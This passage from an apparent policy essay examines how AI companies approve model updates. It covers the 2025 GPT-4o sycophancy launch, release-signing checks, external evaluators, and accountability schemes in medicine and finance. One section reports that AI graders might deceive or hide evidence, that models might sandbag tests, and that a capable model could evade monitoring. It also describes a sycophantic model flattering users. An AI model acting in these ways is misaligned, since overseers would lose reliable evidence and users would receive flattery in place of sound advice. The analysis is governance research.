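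Murati's answer shows what she believed, but not whether Altman deliberately misled her or had misunderstood the lawyers. It also does not settle whether the model needed the board's review, because a model might not need review even if no lawyer had said so. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit concerned OpenAI's shift away from its original non-profit structure, so the verdict does not show whose account of the safety board is right.

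There had been an earlier disagreement about the same joint review. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT‑4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board, according to the article, that Microsoft had tested GPT‑4 in India without the committee's approval. People in a one-country trial are using the model, even if the trial may look too limited to count as a release.

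In both disputes, someone had to rely on another person's word that a model had been approved or needed no approval. A company can make such claims easier to check by recording each exemption as a decision, with a written reason and the name of whoever granted it. Murati could then have asked to see the lawyers' signed record, and would have known to keep asking if there was none.

### Ten small updates

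A large change can avoid needing a signature if it is spread over several small updates, even when everyone classifies each update correctly. Suppose that in 1% of the invented company's test conversations about medication, its chatbot encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. The safety officer must sign any update that raises this rate by more than half a percentage point.

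The company then makes ten updates that each raise the rate by 0.4 percentage points. None needs her signature, so the rate reaches 5% without anyone breaking the rule or approving the total increase. If users have 100,000 such conversations a month, the number with bad advice rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

The company can fix part of this by comparing each update with the last version the safety officer signed, instead of with the version before it. The second update would then need her signature, because it takes the rate to 1.8%, 0.8 points above the signed version. But if she signs, 1.8% becomes the new baseline. She could sign five times on the way to 5% and find each step tolerable. A fixed ceiling of 2% would stop the third update, which takes the rate to 2.2%, whatever she had signed before.

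Comparing against an older version also makes the change easier to measure. In a test of 1,000 conversations, a rise from 1% to 1.4% means about 14 bad answers instead of 10. Chance typically moves the difference between the two counts by about five, so the testers could easily miss the rise. Over all ten updates, the count rises from about 10 to about 50, which they would be unlikely to miss.

The example assumes that the effects simply add up. Updates can also interact, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. Testing the combined model is more practical than testing every pair of updates, since ten updates make 45 pairs, but the test has to be repeated each time the combination changes.

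The laboratories' rules offer some protection against small updates adding up to a large change. Every six months, OpenAI checks whether a model's capabilities have materially changed since the last update of the report, which could catch the combined effect of many small updates. But if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, and later fine-tunes the result, its footnote on fine-tuned models does not make clear whether the finding about the first model can be applied to the third.

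Anthropic compares a new model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards for individual models. If it analyses every small step, each analysis raises the baseline for the next model, and no model may ever count as significantly more capable. This matters less because someone will have examined each step. The Risk Report also covers every publicly deployed model every three to six months, so the two officers eventually see the total change, though possibly after months of use.

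Risk can also grow when the developer changes nothing. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. A customer can also use an approved model for something new. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank or screen them. The original approval stays on file, although the model now does a different job with different legal risks. Erpenbach argues that boards should treat material updates, new integrations and changes of supplier as possible reasons to reopen approval, and should also check periodically whether the system still does what they approved. Only the periodic check would catch a change in use that involved no update.

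### Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving a range of changes in advance is the main remedy for both the number of small changes and their accumulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for AI-enabled medical devices through "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer that expects to retrain its software can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval each time. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

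The invented company could do something similar. In January, the safety officer signs a plan that lets engineers adjust the chatbot's tone and train it further on programming, but not add tools or loosen filters. Every version must keep the rate of bad medical advice below 2%, and the engineers must compare it with both the January version and the previous one. The plan expires after three months. Until then, only updates outside its limits need her signature.

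Documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain parts of this idea. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic notes that a developer might write one risk analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. This record helps staff see when to reopen a decision, but unlike an FDA plan, it does not list the changes they may make in the meantime.

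Someone must still judge whether an update fits this kind of plan. For example, an engineer who instructs a model to be less politically correct could call that a change of tone. Limits on measured behaviour leave less room for interpretation than descriptions of permitted edits, but they catch only the faults that the plan's writer foresaw. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the GPT‑4o update would probably have passed under a plan based on the company's existing tests.

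Medical devices are also an easier case. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans does one task, and its maker can count the strokes it misses and the false alarms it raises. People use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and no short list of tests covers them all. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer, whereas the safety officer works for the company whose plan she approves.

Approval in advance also makes a mistake by the signatory more damaging. If she sets one limit too loosely in January, ten updates may go out before she looks again, whereas reviewing them separately would give her ten chances to notice a problem. A company can reduce the damage by reserving advance approval for updates that it can quickly undo, such as changes to a prompt, and requiring a separate signature for any release of weights.

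## The evidence the signatory sees and what is signed

The safety officer receives each update as a document. She cannot read every conversation the testers had with the new model, so she relies on what other people, many of whom have a stake in her decision, chose to measure, write down and pass on.

### From finished training to release

Suppose the invented company's engineers train twenty candidates for the April version of the chat model and pick the one with the highest score on a test of general usefulness. This makes the winner look better than it is. If all twenty were equally good and chance typically moved each score by one point, the top score would be nearly two points too high. The safety officer sees only that score unless someone tells her about the other nineteen candidates. The engineers could test the winner again on fresh questions, but after weeks of work on it they have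 little reason to, since the new score would probably be lower.

Testers then run the winner through 1,000 conversations about medication, find 14 bad answers and report a rate of 1.4%. That figure doesn't show whether the chatbot told people to skip a vitamin or to stop taking insulin. If the testers work for the head of product, who wants to launch, they may also hesitate to add a test that could cause a delay.

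The model tested may differ from the one users get. For its capability tests, OpenAI uses a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. A signatory who doesn't know which variant produced a score can easily misread it.

Staff compile the results into a capabilities report. At OpenAI they add any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets the results, so whoever compiles the report has to judge what is noteworthy. A tester's remark that the model kept agreeing with her might be left out because it isn't part of any listed test. However, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, which makes a bad result harder to dismiss.

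The safeguards report has a similar problem, because the people who know the filters best often built them. Suppose they report that testers got past the weapons filter in 3 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%, and a patient attacker will try for longer than the testers did. OpenAI asks staff to include notable limitations of the information in this report, but those caveats are easy to cut when someone shortens it.

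Someone will summarize the two reports, because they run to eighty pages and the safety officer has an hour to read them. A product manager who has promised the April version to a customer might write that the filters performed well and that testers had minor comments on tone. Both statements could be defended, but the safety officer would not learn about the insulin, the uncertainty about the filter or the tester's remark.

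The company's advisory committee then votes five to four for release. If its chair writes only that the committee recommends release, the signatory won't learn from the recommendation that four members objected. Those members may not mind, since few people want a reputation for delaying launches.

Finally, the head of product asks the safety officer, "May we release the April version on Monday?" He leaves out other options, such as releasing it to 1% of users first, removing one of the changes or keeping the March version for another week. He also presents the launch as the default and a delay as something she must justify.

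A signatory might approve a model on Friday. If an engineer fixes a small bug and rebuilds the model over the weekend, the company releases a version on Monday that she has not approved.

The signatory can recover some of the lost information in an hour by reading thirty randomly chosen conversations and phoning a tester without the product team on the line.

### What OpenAI knew before it launched the GPT‑4o update

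The sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of such a decision. OpenAI published two accounts of it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Engineers made many versions of it and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, the users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This mattered to the product team because the rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure of success.

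HH also did well on the automated tests, but a model could flatter its users and still pass them. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

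OpenAI judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind it had used in training. If people tend to reward flattery, they will also rate a flattering model well in a trial, so the good results were weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong in training.

The expert testers who thought HH felt off came from the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

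Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff used the word in the channel but not in their formal findings. In that case, whoever made the decision may never have seen the most useful evidence, or may have read the channel and given it little weight.

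OpenAI later described the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". If staff framed it that way at the time, the testers' concerns had to outweigh everything else to stop the release. Staff could have asked what the testers disliked and whether a few more days would be enough to measure it. Instead, OpenAI went by the trial users' approval. It began the release on 24 April and started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

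A second signatory probably would not have stopped the launch if she had read the same package and had a similar background. She would have seen the same good scores and the same vague unease among testers. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI checked on the order of hundreds of signals before release, and said that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. Testers presumably also feel uneasy about some versions that turn out to be fine, so a signatory who stopped every launch that made them uneasy would block many sound updates.

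A second signatory from the Model Behavior team might well have refused to sign, since she would have known what "off" meant. But that knowledge would have come from outside the package, and a sole signatory could have gained it by reading the Slack channel or calling one of the testers.

A sycophancy test would probably have helped more than another reader. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI had begun work on its own. If the package had shown, for example, that HH endorsed users' bad ideas twice as often as the previous version, any signatory would have had a measurement to weigh against the trial results.

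OpenAI promised to add such tests to its launch process and to approve a model's behaviour explicitly at each launch. It said it would treat deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence of the problem was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to explain known limitations when announcing even small updates. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

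OpenAI's promise about blocking matters most to a signatory. Under the old practice, she would have had to defend a delay without a number to support it. OpenAI did not specify how much unease is enough to block an update, so she would still have to use her judgement.

Rolling back HH was also a release decision, because OpenAI had to choose a version to replace it. OpenAI made that decision under pressure over a few days and restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI still used GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

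### What a confirmation should record

A confirmation that consists of a name and a date settles very little afterwards. People may disagree about which version the signatory approved, for what purpose, and what she knew. The safety officer could avoid most of these disputes by filling in eight entries for the April version:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and tool settings |
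| Permitted use | The public chatbot; no fine-tuning by customers |
| Conditions | 1% of users for three days, then everyone if the rate of bad medical advice stays below 2% |
| Residual risk accepted | About 1,400 conversations a month with bad medical advice; testers got past the weapons filter in 3 of 100 attempts |
| Dissent | One tester thinks the model agrees with users too readily; her note is attached |
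| Expiry | 31 July, or earlier if a condition fails |
| Version to restore | The March version, after new tests in April |
| Absence | The head of security may sign, for at most seven days |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will, for practical purposes, always change the code, so anyone can use it to check whether the model running on Monday is the one the safety officer approved on Friday. A chatbot consists of several files, so she needs a hash for each. Its answers also depend on things outside those files. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, and no signatory can approve every user's memory in advance.

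The signatory should describe the residual risk specifically enough that later evidence could show she was wrong. Calling it "acceptable" is too vague for that. If she accepts 1,400 bad conversations a month and the company later counts 6,000, she has a clear reason to reopen the decision.

Dissenters should write their own entries, because a colleague paraphrasing them can easily weaken "the model encourages people to stop their medication" to "some concerns about tone".

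A product team that expects the safety officer to refuse an update could wait until she goes on holiday. The team gains little by waiting if the rule for absences has her name a deputy in advance and the deputy's approvals lapse after a week.

OpenAI's published security rules for models at the High threshold contain something similar. They call for approval of all changes to systems before deployment, with comprehensive records and a way to restore the previous state. However, these rules are about system security, and they do not call for anyone to record dissent or the risk they accept.

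### Signatures that release systems check

A confirmation may be only a record, such as a signed page in a folder. Engineers can then release a model without one, and nobody will know unless they check the folder. A company can instead build the requirement for a confirmation into its release system, the software that puts a new model on the servers.

The company gives the safety officer a secret digital key on a device that only she can unlock. When she approves the April version, the device combines the key with the version's hashes to produce a digital signature. Before the model runs, the release system recalculates the hashes from the actual files and checks that the signature matches the hashes and her key. If an engineer has rebuilt the model since she signed, the hashes differ and the release fails.

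Anyone who can switch off the signature check can bypass it, as with an automatic check on prompts. An administrator of the release system could also add their own signing key. To guard against this, the company can require two people to approve changes to the system, as OpenAI does for critical infrastructure. A sole signatory's control over releases may therefore depend on joint approval of changes to the software that enforces it.

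A strict check can also delay a repair. OpenAI rewrote GPT‑4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, and such a check would have rejected the new prompt until someone signed it. A company can prepare by letting an on-call deputy sign temporary fixes and letting engineers restore any earlier version whose approval has not expired. It also has to decide what happens when an approval expires. Shutting down a chatbot could harm people who depend on it, so the system might warn staff weeks ahead and then switch to an older version that is still approved.

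The check also does not prove that the safety officer read anything. She could sign after glancing at the summary, or lend the unlocked device to an assistant.

### When an AI system writes the evidence

AI systems can save a great deal of time by writing test questions, grading the answers and summarising the results. In April 2025, after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, Johannes Heidecke said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes him as OpenAI's chief of preparedness.

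An AI grader can make ordinary mistakes, such as giving a sycophantic model good marks because it scores agreeable answers too highly. An AI system could also distort the evidence to get a particular result, which is more troubling. Anthropic warns in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that once AI can automate most research or greatly speed it up, AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might also be very good at deception and at obscuring evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of proof, including a careful analysis of whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

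Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does plan to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. Using one AI system to check another is an obvious weakness, but people could not read all the logs.

A model can also distort evidence it didn't write by performing worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds that a model does this, the company's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

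As a precaution, the safety officer can ask which parts of the package an AI system produced and have people redo a random sample of that work. Her testers can also plant known faults. If they add 50 bad answers to the test conversations and the AI grader finds 35 of them, it has caught 70%. If it also reports 14 bad answers of the model's own, the real number is probably closer to 20. This works well when the grader is careless, but a deceptive grader might recognise the planted answers and report only those, so the testers need to make them hard to tell from the model's own.

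### Who puts the findings together at OpenAI

Even accurate reports can mislead a signatory if nobody considers them together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head of safety. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them (covered in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

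OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team. A spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was updated to include the denial and notes that both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff.

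TNW argued that no single team now sees the whole picture and that outsiders no longer know who is accountable for a judgement. In favour of the change, it said that staff can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget about them, whereas a specialist who works beside the engineers may see problems sooner and get them fixed. But that specialist may find it harder to object to a launch that her own team wants.

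The risks interact, which is the best reason for someone to see all of them. OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. The biology lead might accept a model, believing that monitoring would catch anyone using it to make a weapon, while the cybersecurity lead knew that the model could evade the monitoring. Both might write competent reports, and the signatory could still approve a dangerous model after reading summaries of them.

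According to OpenAI, all three leaders report to Jain, who could therefore combine the findings. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group also has that job. The public statements do not show whether either of them does it, which matters more than whether the preparedness team still has its name. In August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking skills. TNW pointed out that something inside the company could therefore still stop a model, though OpenAI did not reveal who had made the decision.

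### Validation by people who did not build the model

Banks have a similar problem with the models they use to price loans or predict losses, because the people who build a model usually want the bank to use it. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, addressed this in guidance known as SR 11‑7. Under the guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be its developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes.

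Validators were to examine whether the model's design and assumptions made sense, check that it kept working as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened. Developers could do some of the testing if independent reviewers examined their work critically. Material changes to a model also called for validation. The supervisors wanted "effective challenge", which they thought depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch, and no influence if executives ignore them.

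In the invented company, a validator would receive the April model itself, choose her own test questions and write directly to the safety officer, who would then have two accounts to compare. This would catch a flattering summary, and perhaps a fault the engineers had not thought to look for. But it would take time, and the people who understand a new model best are usually those who trained it. Banks also have the advantage of being able to compare their forecasts with the number of borrowers who defaulted. An AI company cannot check a forecast about weapons attacks this way because such attacks are very rare.

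In November 2026, OpenAI admitted outside assessors whose work comes fairly close to this kind of validation. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. The team will see unreleased models, training data and test results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

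In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. A four-month study would also finish too late to inform the approval of an update due next week, although it could show whether the tests behind that approval can be trusted.

Anthropic wants external reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company and a reputation that gives them reason to be candid. It requires a full review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the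 Responsible Scaling Officer will ordinarily have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have such reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but it has not promised to try to do so before the two officers approve it.

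## What a signature makes a person answerable for

Suppose the April version of the chat model gives bad medical advice far more often than the safety officer accepted when she approved it. Her name is on the confirmation, so her colleagues know who approved the update. But the matter can end there unless someone can demand an explanation from her, judge her decision and act on that judgement.

### Four parts of accountability

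Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, according to Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Before any of this can start, the forum has to know who the actor is. That makes four parts, and a signature alone covers little more than one of them:

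| Part | What a sole signature gives | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Being identifiable | A name, at least inside the company | Publication, if outsiders are to know whom to ask |
| Having to explain | Whatever the confirmation records | A duty to answer questions |
| Being judged | Nothing | Someone with authority and information |
| Bearing consequences | Nothing | A link between bad decisions and pay, position or the right to practise |

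Bovens counts informal consequences, such as having to defend a decision in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to punish anyone, but it must be able to, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A company that publishes its reasons for a launch gives a forum information to judge, but someone still has to read it and be able to respond.

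It also matters who the forum is. Suppose the safety officer answers only to the chief executive, who has promised the April version to a customer. He will question her closely about a delay and hardly at all about a launch. All four parts of accountability are present, and together they put pressure on her to sign. Adding a regulator or a board might correct this, though she would then face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same person by different standards.

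Accountability comes after the fact. It stops a bad update only if the signatory expects to face questions and decides differently because of them.

### One name and many hands

The best argument for a sole signatory is that a group can spread blame so thinly that nobody answers for anything. Suppose a user stops taking insulin on the April version's advice. Everyone involved in approving that version could have a decent excuse that is also true. The engineer could say that his own adjustment was harmless. The tester could say that nobody asked her to sort bad answers by severity. The product manager could say that the report was too long to keep the tester's caveats, and the advisory committee could say that it relied on the product manager's summary.

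This is the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions. In a responsibility void, nobody involved is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The insulin case looks more like fragmentation, since the manager is responsible for a misleading summary and the engineer for one adjustment at most.

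A sole signatory is responsible for approving the whole update. She also cannot excuse herself by saying that someone else would have released the April version if she hadn't, because nobody else could have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse worked for one member of a group, it would work for every member, and no one would be responsible.

Joint approval brings the excuse back only under some rules. Under a two-of-two rule, either signatory could have stopped the release by refusing, so neither can claim that it would have happened anyway. Under a two-of-three rule, if all three sign, each can truthfully claim that. Thompson would still count each signature as a cause, because it would have been necessary if one of the others had been missing. But for a company that wants clear personal responsibility, a two-of-two rule is less risky than a two-of-three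 rule.

Thompson does not recommend putting all the blame on one person. His 1980 article argued for judging officials by what they personally caused and could have avoided, and rejected both hierarchical and collective responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observed that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for others at fault often stops there. If the safety officer resigned over the insulin case, the product manager might go on writing the same kind of summary.

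Thompson thinks the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 made a related mistake when it chose not to blame individuals. A reader who learns only that agencies failed to share information cannot tell whose job to redesign. So finding out who did what is useful even if nobody will be punished.

Thompson proposes appointing people to oversee how an organisation works and holding them responsible if they fail to fix its faults. The safety officer could not have foreseen that this manager would cut this caveat, but she should have known that people who want to launch tend to shorten bad news. If she had the authority to let testers write their own summaries, she can fairly be asked why she didn't use it. Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these aims conflict, because insiders learn the most from colleagues they are friendly with.

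### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

The closest working example of a sole signatory is in the European Union's medicine factories. Every company licensed to make medicines there must name at least one Qualified Person, according to *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?*, and no batch may be sold until a Qualified Person has certified it.

Under EU Directive 2001/83, a Qualified Person normally needs a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years of practical experience with licensed manufacturers. People with longer degrees need less experience. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person while they investigate a failure of duty. An AI company, by contrast, can choose anyone as its final signatory.

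The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains in detail how certification works. Suppose one factory presses a batch of paracetamol tablets, a second puts them into blister packs, and a Qualified Person at a third company certifies the finished product. The Qualified Person at the packing site signs a statement that the packing complied with the rules and with the agreement between the companies, and takes responsibility for that step. The Qualified Person who certifies the batch can rely on this statement, but must still ensure that every site has completed the necessary steps.

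The person who certifies a batch must personally do only three things: ensure that her company's licence allows the certification, comply with any extra duties under national law, and enter the certification in a register. She can delegate another 21 tasks, such as checking the test results, the audits of suppliers, and whether an open complaint casts doubt on the batch. She remains responsible for these tasks, and needs continuing assurance that the people and systems she relies on are reliable. She must also know in detail the steps she takes responsibility for.

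One person can realistically take responsibility for work she could not do alone if the people in charge of each part sign for it. The AI company's safety officer cannot repeat every test, but she could require the head of testing to sign a statement that his team tested the exact version up for release, and the head of security to sign one about the filters. If either statement turned out to be false, the company would know who had made it.

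But the system involves more signatures than "sole signatory" suggests. A manufacturing site in the EU that does part of the work must have its own Qualified Person confirm that part. If the Qualified Person at the packing site refuses, the batch cannot go ahead. That person in effect has a veto, but only over the packing, and the Qualified Person at the end of the process gives the final certification.

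A Qualified Person's final decision is also narrower than an AI signatory's. She certifies that the company made and tested the batch as the rules and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. Regulators already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks when they granted that authorisation. If a batch fails a registered specification, she cannot certify it. If something unexpected happens in production but the batch still meets its specifications, she may consider certifying it after a thorough investigation, provided the effect on quality, safety and effectiveness is negligible.

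An AI company could copy the Qualified Person arrangement most easily for routine updates, where a signatory could check that each update stayed within a plan approved in advance. The arrangement is a weaker precedent for releasing a new model, because the signatory has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

All four parts of accountability apply to the Qualified Person. Her name is on the certificate, the register stays open to inspectors for at least five years, and the authorities can judge her conduct and suspend her. Her employer is also accountable, because the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and effectiveness throughout its life.

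### Two officers and one set of accounts

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certification of each annual and quarterly report. Congress passed the act after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals mainly with what the signing officers must have done before signing. Each officer states that they have reviewed the financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehoods, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff who play a significant part in them.

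Section 906 adds criminal penalties, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

Both offences require the officer to know that something is wrong. An officer who signs without reading the report commits neither, so section 906 on its own gives officers a reason to remain ignorant. Section 302 reduces that incentive, since an officer who has not reviewed the report cannot honestly certify that they have. Thompson holds that ignorance excuses someone only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, so he would not excuse an officer who signed without reading.

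The two signatures did not prevent fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive, partly over his certifications, and he became the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, an Alabama judge found him liable for almost $2.9 billion in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower.

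The HealthSouth case shows that joint approval can fail, because the second signatory was part of the fraud. It also shows why signing a false report does not automatically lead to a conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew the reports were false, and they failed even though his own finance chiefs testified against him. Criminal cases over certifications have been rare since then.

Joint approval need not weaken legal responsibility. Under the act, each officer answers for their own certification and cannot defend it by pointing out that a colleague also signed. An AI company could do the same by having each signatory state separately what they reviewed and what risk they accepted.

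It is harder to say whether certification makes accounts more accurate, because Congress tightened the rules on auditing and internal controls at the same time. In June 2002, before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, and two studies measured how the stock market reacted. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no notable reaction in share prices, trading volume or volatility, whether or not a company's officers had certified on time. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the shares of about forty bank holding companies rose by roughly half a percent more than expected around the time of certification.

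Banks may differ because outsiders find it hard to tell what their loans are worth, so investors learn more from a sworn statement. AI models are at least as hard to judge from outside, which would make Hirtle's result more relevant. But both studies measured what investors thought of a signature, not whether the officers took more care before signing.

### Named duties in British finance

Britain took a broader approach after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and insurers since the end of 2018.

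A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities and keep a map of who is responsible for what. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, including when they delegate, so a careless manager can be at fault without having known that anything was wrong. This duty is stricter than the one in section 906, though the possible punishments are milder.

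Under the regime, if a bank's computers fail, the regulator can look up who was responsible for technology. The regime does not make anyone a sole signatory. The bank's board can still take decisions together, and a project may need several approvals.

One such failure resembled a bad software release. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them had trouble using their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB was managing its main supplier properly, and in particular that he had relied on the supplier's assurances without enough scrutiny. Someone who approves an AI model update on a colleague's word that the filters work could make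 the same mistake. Most of the financial penalty fell on TSB itself, which regulators had fined £48.65 million a few months earlier.

The regulator's own review, the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), was favourable. Among survey respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

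These figures deserve some suspicion. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objected that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions. A small sample can be good enough if it is balanced, as the PRA said this one was. The larger problem is that firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA urged caution for that reason. It also cited a survey of bank employees by the independent Banking Standards Board. The share who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is better evidence, since the employees had less reason to please the regulator, but other changes in banking could explain the rise.

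The records of action against individuals are less impressive. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, although there were some 7,850 senior posts. Either very few managers had misbehaved or firms were not reporting them, and the PRA could not say how many notifications there should have been. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016. Firms had cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but separate rules on pay already existed, and the PRA could not find an additional effect from the regime.

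The regulator had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, but firms may have withdrawn some applications because they expected a refusal. They withdrew 98 out of 1,360 in the year to September 2020.

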